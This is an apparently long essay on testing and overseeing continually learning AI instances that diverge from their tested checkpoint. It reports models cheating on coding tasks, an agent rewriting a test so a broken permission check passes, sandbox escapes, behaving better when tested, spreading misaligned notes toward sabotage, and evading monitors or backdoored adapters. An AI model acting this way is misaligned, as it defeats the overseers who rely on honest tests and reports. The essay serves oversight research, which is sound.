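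Byrnes may be too pessimistic about fixed references, at least over short periods. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, stored scores from the safety-trained model kept unsafe replies rare even when some of the customer's data was harmful. But those experiments tested one round of fine-tuning on a small model, and Byrnes is concerned with systems that keep learning until they have moved far beyond the original data.

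#### Legibility

Byrnes notes that people write the learning and inference procedures of today's AI systems in readable code, and that only the learned content is hard to understand. He expects the same of brain-like AGI. Researchers might decipher any one item in its model of the world, but there could be millions, and some would be as hard to put into words as the habits of a charming salesperson. The content would also keep changing, so researchers would have to pause the system repeatedly to study it, while less careful competitors let theirs run.

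Language-model instances are easier to study than brain-like AGIs as long as their shared weights stay frozen. Researchers can study those weights once, use the results for every customer, and then look separately at each customer's notes or adapter. With two brain-like AGIs raised apart, they would have to study each one from scratch, because even if they found where one stored its concept of a contract, they wouldn't know where to look in the other.

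#### Merging

Patel imagines human-like AIs on a server that copy and merge what they learn. Copying is easy for any software, but merging is harder when systems learned separately, even if they learned the same thing.

Suppose two tiny networks both compute the absolute value of a number. Each has two internal units. A unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. One network has the weights (1, −1) and the other has (−1, 1). Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

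The two networks do the same job with their units in a different order. This mismatch is less likely between instances descended from one checkpoint, or between recent copies of a brain-like AGI, because their units start out in corresponding places. What they learn can still conflict, as when the two corrections for the letter-writing model combined into something that fitted neither lesson.

### Earlier ideas about copied minds

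Writers on mind uploading considered diverging copies well before language models became useful. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed *emulations*, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to take over most human work. Emulations would be easy to copy, and the copies would diverge and interact. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also make it easier to override human values. In a summary of the argument, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of a superorganism's advantages to the ease of duplicating emulations and preserving individuals with useful traits.

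Shulman's argument doesn't depend on brain emulations, which one participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, thought very unlikely to matter economically. In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

Some of his assumptions hold for language models. The models are easy to copy, and groups of agents already work together. His assumption that copies diverge holds only if they have memory, adapters or changing weights, so it fails for frozen models. Self-sacrifice matters less than it would for emulations. A copy of a human mind would presumably inherit a fear of death, but a user or operator can close a language-model session without first selecting for instances that accept this.

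Evolutionary pressure between language-model instances would require successful ones to pass on what they have learned. For example, a company could copy the memory of its best-rated service agent to all the others. If that agent had earned its ratings with unjustified refunds, as in Shao and colleagues' simulation, the habit would spread to the others.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson took Shulman's paper as further support for an idea he had debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind with well-integrated values would soon rule the world. For a group of copies to act as one mind, their values have to stay close while their knowledge and skills diverge. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. Another said this seemed correct and would undermine Shulman's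 argument if true. Someone also suggested that a large organism could tolerate some drift, as long as the dissenting parts were few or weak.

Experiments on language models give some support to the doubt that values can be separated from job skills. Opus 4.8 cheated far more often on programming tasks once it had notes from legitimate test repairs, although the notes were about how to do a job. Copies that do different work can therefore come to differ in how honestly they behave, even if no one tries to change their values. An owner who keeps the original can replace a copy that has drifted, but loses whatever that copy learned on the job.

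## Which instance was evaluated, and what does the result say about the others?

Copies of a model that do different jobs can come to behave differently, but before release testers can examine only the original. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a government body tests a model M. The body receives M from the developer, evaluates it and reports on its capabilities and risks, and the developer then deploys M. The report describes what users get only because the developer deploys the same model that the body tested.

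### When the tested model isn't the released one

The evaluated model and the released one can differ even if no weights change after release. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to a prompt, and it turns the votes into ratings.

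People couldn't download the version of Maverick that earned that score, so anyone who chose the model for its rating was relying on a test of a different version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the released version in 32nd place.

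Choosing the highest-rated of many variants also tends to inflate the reported rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, and notes that a few companies could withdraw scores they didn't like. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their measured ratings vary by chance with standard deviation σ. The highest rating will then be about 2σ too high on average, even if the company releases exactly the variant that received it.

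Safeguards can also change which model answers a request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, which the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations tested before release. But when Fable's safeguards block a request, a different model answers it: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

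Testing a different version from the one released can be sensible if the testers know which of the two is more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests without the additional safeguards that users' instances have. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. If a version with fewer restraints can't do something dangerous, the released version probably can't either. The same inference doesn't work for an instance that has learned from a customer, because it may have become more or less dangerous than the reference checkpoint.

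### CodeBot after six months

Barez illustrates the effect of learning with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default, so it passes its tests. After release, its weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

Over the next six months, CodeBot learns about exploits from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them, so the original report on its capabilities is now wrong. Other users argue with its refusals, and most of them are professionals or annoyed developers. If updates reward CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns that giving in is usually right, and it starts to give in to people with bad intentions too. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to be more careful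 when answering them.

Repeating the tests would reveal the new knowledge of exploits and the weaker refusals. It wouldn't reveal that CodeBot is careful mainly during tests.

Barez excludes memory stores from this argument because they are easier to repair than weights, but they can make a test result obsolete just as easily. When Liang and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 with its notes about prioritising speed, it skipped an optional safety check before a harmful action in 72% of simulated coding tasks. A test in a fresh session, without those notes, would have missed almost all of these skipped checks.

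### Many tests of one instance, or a few tests of many

Suppose a developer wants to know the average rate of unsafe replies across a million adapted instances. The result of test *j* on instance *i* can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average rate across all instances, bᵢ is how far this instance's own rate is from the average, and eᵢⱼ is chance variation from one test to the next. Let s_b be the standard deviation of the differences between instances, and s_w that of the variation within one instance. If testers choose *n* instances at random and test each one *m* times, the variance of their estimate is

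s_b²/n + s_w²/(nm)

Running more tests on the same instances increases *m*, which reduces only the second term, so testers must add instances to reduce the first. For a frozen model, s_b is zero, so ten thousand tests of one copy are as good as one test of each of ten thousand copies.

Suppose the average instance gives unsafe replies 10% of the time and s_b is 10 percentage points. Because each reply is either safe or unsafe, s_w² is 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.10² = 0.08. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 tests.

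| Instances tested | Tests of each | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 points |

The 10,000 tests of a single instance measure that instance's rate very precisely, but they say little about the average. Gaining access to more instances may be expensive, though, since it can require a customer's permission and a safe copy of private notes. For a given budget, the best number of tests per instance is

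m = (s_w/s_b) × √(cost of adding an instance / cost of one test)

If adding an instance costs as much as 100 tests, the best choice in this example is about 28 tests of each.

Published results can look more general than they are. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. If the scenarios are roughly independent, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. The estimate is precise for the tested model, but it doesn't measure s_b, so we can't tell how much the rate would vary among instances with a year of different experience.

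Chance differences also add to s_b. In Liang and colleagues' study, Opus 4.7 wrote a note in only about 70% of sessions where users asked for rigorous feedback, so the same request left a lasting note in some instances but not in others.

### What 300 clean instances rule out

An acceptable average can hide a few dangerous instances. Suppose a fraction *p* of all instances has some serious fault, such as readily helping strangers to write attack code. If testers choose *n* instances at random from a very large population, the probability that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

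p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If testers find no fault in 300 instances, the upper bound on the share of instances with the fault is about 1%. In a population of a million, up to about 10,000 instances could still have it. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, testers would need to examine about 300,000 instances and find no fault, or somewhat fewer if the population is only a million. A study of 300 separately adapted instances would already be large by the usual standards of AI testing.

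The calculation also assumes that the test never misses a fault. If it detects a faulty instance with probability *d*, the bound rises to about 3/(nd). Suppose faulty instances misbehave only once in a hundred tests. If 300 instances are tested once each, there is a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour even if nearly all of them are faulty. With 100 tests of each, a faulty instance has a 63% chance of showing the fault, and the bound falls to about 1.6%. Repeated tests therefore help to find faults that appear at random, but not faults that appear only in situations the tests leave out.

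Tests of a single model before release miss some problems. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a team ran about 12 kinds of assessment in 24 hours before making the model available in agent tools. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored internal use.

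The sample must also be random and the instances independent. Customers who volunteer for a study may use their assistants more carefully than others do. If 300 instances come from 30 companies and everyone at a company shares one memory store, the instances may count as only 30 independent observations, which raises the bound to about 9.5%. The result also holds only for the day of the test. If one in a thousand sound instances develops the fault each month, a million instances will produce about 1,000 new cases within a month.

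Testers can find faults faster by looking for histories that seem likely to cause them. In the example of the lawyer and the security tester, they would start with the security tester's history. But a sample chosen this way can't show how common the fault is among all users.

### Following an instance through time

A study of agent memory that runs for months has to separate changes in the agent from changes in the work it receives. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent with memory 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox from the 20 months before August 2001, as the company neared collapse. The agent's violations, such as leaks of private information, increased over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

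To remove this effect, the researchers kept the test questions fixed and varied only the amount of memory. They built a memory store from the first ℓ interactions, then asked the agent the questions in read-only mode so that the test didn't change the store. They also put each question to the same model without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

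In one of their illustrations, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's records in its reply. Nobody attacked the system, and each memory operation worked as intended.

Across several types of memory store, violations caused by memory became more common as ℓ grew. Experiments that shuffled the interactions suggested that the content of the memory mattered more than its order. Some of the test questions came from cases that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so the rates on those questions don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend, at lower rates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, between an agent with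 its accumulated memory and the same agent after a reset.

Real users respond to what the agent writes, and their responses become part of its next experience, whereas email from an old mailbox stays the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study this whole process, an approach they call *trajectory-centred evaluation*. Testing every instance after every update would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user. They propose instead simulating many histories before release to find out how instances can develop, and forecasting how each instance in use will develop.

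For the simulations, evaluators would run many instances in parallel through long series of sessions. They could write the inputs themselves, have other models play users who react to the replies, or let the instance choose what to do next. The instances would learn from these sessions as they would in use. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning to run standard tests. With enough simulated security testers, they could estimate how many instances become too willing to write attack code, and after how much work.

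The forecasts would come from a *predictive monitor*, a separate program trained on the results of these simulations. Each training example would contain an instance's state, the interactions that followed and its test results afterwards. The monitor could then estimate a real instance's future behaviour from its state and likely next tasks. It should also report its uncertainty and flag when an instance is becoming harder to predict or when someone seems to be steering it deliberately.

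Developers calibrate ordinary safety monitors on the released checkpoint. A monitor may therefore keep raising false alarms about a type of request that an instance has since learned to handle well, and it may miss failures in the instance that the checkpoint never had.

Parts of this plan have worked on a small scale. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent replies. It caught 97.0% of violations caused by memory on one set of new questions and 98.4% on another. These figures don't include false alarms, and predicting the next reply is much easier than predicting behaviour three months ahead. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for a research programme, and the full combination of simulations and long-range forecasts is still a proposal.

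### Small differences and hidden end states

Forecasting works best when similar instances with similar experiences stay similar. In chaotic systems they don't. A small initial difference d₀ grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. The time until the difference reaches some size *D* is (1/λ) · ln(D/d₀). Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast only a little. If differences double every week, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten weeks. Weather forecasters have this problem even though they understand the equations well.

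A learning assistant could behave like this if, for example, one word in an early note affected which notes it retrieved, and those notes affected which ones it wrote next. Randomness in its replies wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

Simulations can also miss some of the states that instances settle into. An *attractor* is a region of states that a system moves towards and then tends to stay in. A system can have several, and different starting points or experiences can lead to different ones. One assistant might settle into asking for permission before every important action, and another into never asking. Users can strengthen such a pattern by praising it. If one history in 100,000 leads to a harmful attractor, 300 simulated histories have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and all 300 instances could look stable and safe.

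In both cases, a problem is easier to find than to rule out. Two nearly identical instances that diverge exponentially would demonstrate chaos, and one simulation that ends somewhere new would reveal another attractor. Showing that neither exists would require knowing every state the system could reach. Attackers make this harder because they can search for input sequences that no ordinary user would send.

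How often real assistants have these problems is still unknown, and the evidence is mixed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results with randomly ordered interactions suggest that small differences in history often don't matter much. But Shao and colleagues' service agent abruptly became unsafe after a long stable period, and Gemma's final accuracy depended heavily on the order of its training tasks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers can design systems that are easier to forecast. One option is a *contractive* update rule, which brings two instances closer together whenever they have the same experience. If each update leaves only 90% of the existing difference between two instances, and new differences in experience add at most δ per update, then instances that start out identical can never differ by more than δ/(1 − 0.9), or 10δ. However, this rule also makes old lessons fade. After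 22 updates, a single lesson has about a tenth of its original effect, so a lawyer would often have to remind her assistant of her preferences. The researchers also suggest limiting how much experience an instance accumulates, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

They consider the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this is possible, but answer that only experiments on existing systems could settle it. Another objection is that developers already can't test every agent that users build from a model. They agree, and see this as another reason to study trajectories, since those agents also learn from context and may have memory.

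A more practical critic could argue that filtering a model's outputs is enough. The researchers reply that filters would still catch plainly harmful text but could miss new abilities and habits, or detect them too late. This reply is convincing for cases like the agent that rewrote a test so that a broken permission check would pass, since each line of the change could look like ordinary work. It is weaker for requests with obviously harmful answers, which a filter can catch regardless of how the instance came to comply.

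Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and adversarial testing, which some say developers already use to explore possible behaviour, do not account for what is known about how a particular instance is used. They also reject the standard approach from older research on continual learning, which tests a system on all its tasks after every step. That works with a short list of tasks, but a general assistant has no such list, and there may be a separate assistant for every user.

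### Months of memory are hard to fake

Simulated histories are useful only if they resemble real ones. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen doubts that they always can. He imagines an AI that works for its developer and occasionally notices that it dislikes how the company treats AIs. Usually nothing comes of this, but once in a while it leaves a note that makes later instances care more about the subject. Those instances leave further notes, until the concern is strong enough to motivate sabotage. Tests before release might miss the behaviour because it was still so rare.

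Testers could fill a memory store with invented notes until it was as large as a real one. But in a real store, earlier notes have influenced what the agent did, which notes it wrote next and which it kept. Mallen points out that testers may be unable to reproduce this long chain of causes. Even weak selection can have a large effect over many rounds. If a type of note becomes 1% more common relative to others each round, it will be about 2.7 times as common after 100 rounds and about 145 times as common after 500. A store written all at once would contain such notes at their original, low frequency.

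Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that content matters more than order, so testers could copy the typical contents of old stores without reproducing their history. This partly answers Mallen, but it would work only for kinds of content that testers have already seen in real stores. It wouldn't work before the first release, when no store has months of real use behind it. Mallen himself calls the spread of misaligned values speculative because there are no clear examples yet.

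A simulation also has to convince the model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were in a test more often than its other recent models did, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how these choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the test results are too favourable.

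Memory could make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. An agent with a year of notes about one law firm may notice that they never mention a supposed colleague. If nearly all agents serving real users have stored memories, an empty memory could also be a sign of a test.

### Cost, and learning from the test

Testing real instances during use avoids having to invent histories, but Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually. In her scenario, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates each minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day. If a set of tests took one hour, testing every version of one company's model would require 60 sets running at all times.

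Sampling would reduce the amount of testing, but Chan also warns that models may adapt to tests they see repeatedly. CodeBot could learn from its testers' reactions just as it learns from its users. Barez likewise fears that a model would learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

Read-only tests prevent the most direct form of this problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents could not store anything from the test questions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues would switch learning off during each test. But suppose an operator resets every instance that fails and leaves the others running. Instances that have become safe will survive, and so will unsafe ones that recognise the test. After many rounds of resets, the test may be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining unsafe instances, even though no instance ever remembered being tested.

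Operators could test more instances more often if each check took fewer resources. Chan suggests *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether two related inputs get consistent answers, so testers don't need to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An assistant should be equally strict about a dangerous request whether or not the user praises the assistant. Metamorphic testing suits adapted instances because the best answer to an ordinary question may differ between customers. Chan also mentions classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which can perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. She says researchers haven't yet applied these methods to continual learning, and she thinks they probably won't be sufficient.

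Barez hopes that researchers will learn to check the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If they knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates without sending the model thousands of prompts. They might also find damage in the features before it affected behaviour. No mature method can yet track such features as a model learns.

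Checking the weights would help mainly with instances whose weights change. An instance that learns only through notes keeps its refusal mechanisms intact, but a note about a customer's hobbies can make a harmful request look harmless, so the request doesn't trigger them. A weight check would not detect this failure.

### When testing the released checkpoint may be enough

Tests on the released checkpoint may still be good enough for some learning systems. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares three ways to audit a system with long-term memory. A company can create synthetic memory stores, which increases the resources each audit needs. It can test instances at regular intervals after release, which takes even more resources. Or it can test the model without simulating real use and hope that the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism about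 the third option for systems that learn through text and can't diverge too far from the tested checkpoint, but it predicts that such tests will be less reliable than they are today.

This optimism is reasonable because an operator can read and remove the notes, and the weights are still the ones that were tested. Some models, such as Fable 5 in Liang and colleagues' cheating tests, are also fairly resistant to misleading notes.

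But Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions in the same study show that text and fixed weights aren't enough by themselves. Limiting the size of a memory store doesn't limit its effect on behaviour, and results from an empty store can't show which models are resistant.

Divergence is easier to check when instances share the same fixed weights and differ only in the text they load. Testers can give the reference checkpoint many different memory stores and repeat their usual tests with each one, which lets them estimate s_b directly without waiting months for every result. Stores from real customers who agree to share them would be better than invented ones, because they would include the causal history that Mallen thinks is hard to fake. This method doesn't work for instances whose weights have changed, since testers would need each instance's own weights or adapter.

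Developers already have many of the tests they would need to measure how a user's history affects a model's safety. Anthropic's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 reports single-turn tests, conversations of several turns and tasks for agents. Results from the longer conversations differed from those for single requests. In these conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance. Even a short history can therefore matter, and many users now have much longer ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, Claude now combines its memories from chats and from Cowork, a product that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Running the existing tests with memory stores that are a day, a month and a year old would show whether unsafe behaviour becomes more common as these histories grow, and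 how much it varies between users.

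## How can many diverged instances be overseen?

A provider can learn from a random sample that about one instance in a thousand has become too willing to write attack code. To correct those instances, the provider has to find them, which means checking every instance. People can't do this for a million customers, so software has to do most of the checking. The available methods differ in what they can find and in how much work each extra instance adds.

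### Reading the notes automatically

If instances learn only through text, a language model can read every memory store and flag worrying entries for a person to review. The provider needs access to the notes and a rough idea of what to look for, such as a blanket permission to skip confirmation or a standing goal that the user never set. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter on memory only has to examine what an agent kept, which is usually far less than what it saw. Reading the whole store also gives a monitor an overview of what the agent knows, which the agent's actions on a single task could not provide.

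Reading a million full stores of 8,192 tokens each, the largest size that *PersonaMem-v3* tested, means processing about 8.2 billion tokens, and that total grows in proportion to the number of instances. Reading only the entries that have changed since the last check would take much less computation, but it would miss a new note that is dangerous only in combination with an old one, like the notes about pest control and the neighbour's dog.

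False alarms also take up reviewers' time. For illustration, suppose one store in a thousand contains a dangerous note, and the reading model catches 95% of these stores but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million stores, it flags 950 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the stores that reach a reviewer are dangerous. To raise that share to half, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught slightly more than the 95% assumed here, but it only had to judge the notes retrieved for one request, which is probably easier than judging a whole store against every request that might come later.

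A provider can't identify a harmful store of notes by reading it if every note is harmless on its own, as in the stores Guo and colleagues used. The provider has to test how a model behaves with the notes in its context, which takes more work than reading them.

### A limit on distance from the reference checkpoint

A provider can measure how far an instance has diverged even when nobody can read what it has learned. Barez's proposals for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative include *drift bounds*, which would require each deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. To calculate the divergence, the provider would need the output probabilities of both the instance and the reference checkpoint on the same inputs.

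Suppose the reference checkpoint refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time, and an adapted instance refuses it 90% of the time. The instance now complies ten times as often. With the adapted instance first, the divergence on that request is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats

(A *nat* is the unit of divergence calculated with natural logarithms.) If only one input in 1,000 is a request of this kind and nothing else has changed, the average divergence is about 0.00014 nats.

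A harmless habit can easily produce a larger divergence. If the instance starts ending 60% of its letters with "Kind regards", up from 50%, the divergence on letters is about 0.02. If a tenth of all inputs ask for letters, the average over all inputs is 0.002, which is 14 times the effect of the weaker refusals. A limit strict enough to catch the refusals would therefore flag almost every instance that had learned anything.

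If a fraction *f* of inputs are dangerous requests and the average divergence is limited to ε, the divergence on those requests can reach ε/f. With a limit of 0.001 nats and one dangerous request in 1,000 inputs, it can reach 1 nat, enough for the refusal rate to fall from 99% to about 64%. Even if the instance stopped refusing all of these requests, the average divergence would be only 0.0046 nats.

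The provider can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of request that matters. For example, it could send each instance 100 requests of one kind and flag the instance if it complies with five or more. This test would catch about 98% of instances whose refusal rate has fallen to 90%, and wrongly flag about 0.3% of those that still refuse 99% of the time. With 20 kinds of request and a million instances, each round of testing would need 2 billion replies. About 66,000 instances would be wrongly flagged on at least one test, although a second round would clear nearly all of them. The number of replies needed grows with the number of instances multiplied by the number of kinds, and the tests would still miss changes in any kind of request they left out.

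A provider could also enforce a limit during learning by blocking any change that exceeds it. If the limit applied to every input, the assistant could learn little, since learning even the date of the lawyer's hearing produced a divergence of about 6.4 nats. The limit therefore has to apply only to inputs on which the provider wants no learning, and someone has to list those inputs in advance.

### Comparing internal activity

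A model's internal activity can show a change that a list of test questions happens to miss. One method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for particular character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, a *persona vector* is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activity when the model shows the trait) − (average activity when it doesn't)

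Software can automatically produce the vector v from a plain description of a trait such as flattery. A monitor then measures how far an instance's activations extend along v, which takes very little computation per token. Operators can also subtract a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs, to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests a similar measurement for a model's default character as an assistant. A single number could be monitored in real time to detect when an instance drifts away from that character. The researchers reduced drift by capping activity along the measured direction, though they describe using such a cap in real products as an open problem. Both methods detect only the traits that someone has chosen to measure, so they could miss an instance that became much better at writing attack code while its manner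 stayed ordinary.

#### Traces of the training data

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that doesn't need a list of traits. They had a model read 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity in its middle layer on the first five tokens of each text. At each position they calculated

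δ = average over texts of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

δ reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers translated δ into words that included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added a multiple of δ to the activity of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model put recipes into answers to unrelated questions.

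The researchers then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, had been trained to do. Given the results from δ and five prompts to each model, the agent recognised the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. A score of at least 4 out of 5 usually required finding specific details. The first agent scored that high for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

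These traces are strongest when all the training data concern one narrow subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent scored higher on average than the mark given for recognising the broad subject. Broad training, the kind that produces chat assistants, left few or no traces, while more realistic training on a professional field left some. Training on a law firm's mixed correspondence might therefore leave traces that are hard to read. Mixing stored safety examples into a customer's data, which preserves the model's refusals, might also make the traces fainter, though Minder and colleagues tested ordinary web text, not safety examples.

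The method processes about 50,000 tokens per instance, six times as many as a full memory store holds. The model only has to read these tokens, without generating any, and the provider needs to process the reference checkpoint only once.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an extra adapter on many artificial weight changes with known descriptions. When this adapter is attached to a fine-tuned model, the model describes in plain language how its training changed it. The descriptions were accurate in two trial settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts. If the method also works on customers' adapters, a reviewer could read a summary of weight changes much like a note. But a wrong summary would be hard to notice, because the reviewer has no original text to compare it with.

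#### Reading adapters as data

A provider can also examine an adapter without running the model. The difficulty is that different numbers can describe the same adapter. The correction is the product *BA*, and for any invertible matrix *R*,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

Two adapters can thus contain completely different numbers and behave identically. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) built classifiers that take this into account. They trained 2,000 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on different selections of science questions, then used the classifiers to predict each tuned model's score on an exam. The best classifier explained 98.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 10.7% for a simple network that received the raw numbers.

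Predicting which of 19 sources had supplied an adapter's training questions was much harder. The best classifier was right 62.5% of the time, not far above guessing. The researchers suggested that such classifiers could also detect harmful fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

Later work has tested one kind of harmful fine-tuning, *backdoors*, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in its input. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, described each adapter by 20 statistics of its weights. A simple classifier used these to separate poisoned adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy on three families of models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using statistics about the size of each correction. Testing the model with prompts instead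 takes more compute with every added prompt and can miss the backdoor if no prompt resembles the trigger.

These results may not carry over to ordinary drift, because the backdoors were planted deliberately and the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of them. Measures of size also have a limitation that Putterman and colleagues describe for a similar set of features. Flipping the sign of *B* reverses the correction but leaves these measures unchanged, so an adapter that strengthens refusals could have the same measurements as one that weakens them.

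Weight classifiers nevertheless require the least work of these methods when there are many instances to check. Even for a model with 175 billion parameters, Putterman and colleagues' classifiers needed at most a few seconds per adapter. Most of the work comes at the beginning, because the provider has to train and label thousands of example adapters, and probably has to repeat this for each new reference checkpoint.

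### Fixed classifiers and tests of consistency

Another option is to leave the instances alone and check their traffic. A provider can train a classifier to recognise dangerous requests and replies, then keep it fixed so that no customer's history can change it. The same classifier serves every instance, so the computation it needs depends on the amount of traffic, not the number of instances. But if it reads only one exchange at a time, it can't take into account that the security tester has permission to attack a network, so it will either block her legitimate work or allow the same request from someone without permission.

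A *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, takes less compute but depends more on the instance. A typical probe computes a score w · h + b, where *h* is the activity and *w* and *b* are fixed. If an adapter shifts the activity by δ for every request, every score shifts by w · δ. Suppose the probe flags scores above 0, and dangerous requests score about 2 on the reference checkpoint. An adapter that shifts every score by −3 lowers the scores of dangerous requests to about −1, so the probe misses them. The provider could measure and correct this shift for each adapter, but only if it is about the same for all requests.

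The provider also has to keep the classifier's verdicts out of whatever the instance learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that learned from a monitor's scores would in effect be training to evade the monitor.

A provider can also run metamorphic tests, which check that an irrelevant change does not alter an assistant's behaviour. To look for the effect Guo and colleagues found, it could send an assistant a harmful question about starting fires, once with the notes about hiking trips in its memory store and once without. If the assistant refused only when the notes were absent, that would show that harmless notes had weakened its refusal.

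Each test needs at least two replies from every instance, so the work grows with the number of instances, as it does for other behavioural tests. The main gap is that these tests miss any change that affects both versions equally. An assistant that writes attack code for anyone who asks, in any tone and with any notes, passes every such test. The provider therefore has to compare at least some replies with those of the reference checkpoint.

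### Approving updates before they take effect

A provider can run any of these checks before an update reaches the customer. The maker of the programming tool Cursor already does this for one shared model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of its coding model, treats their reactions as rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The company then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

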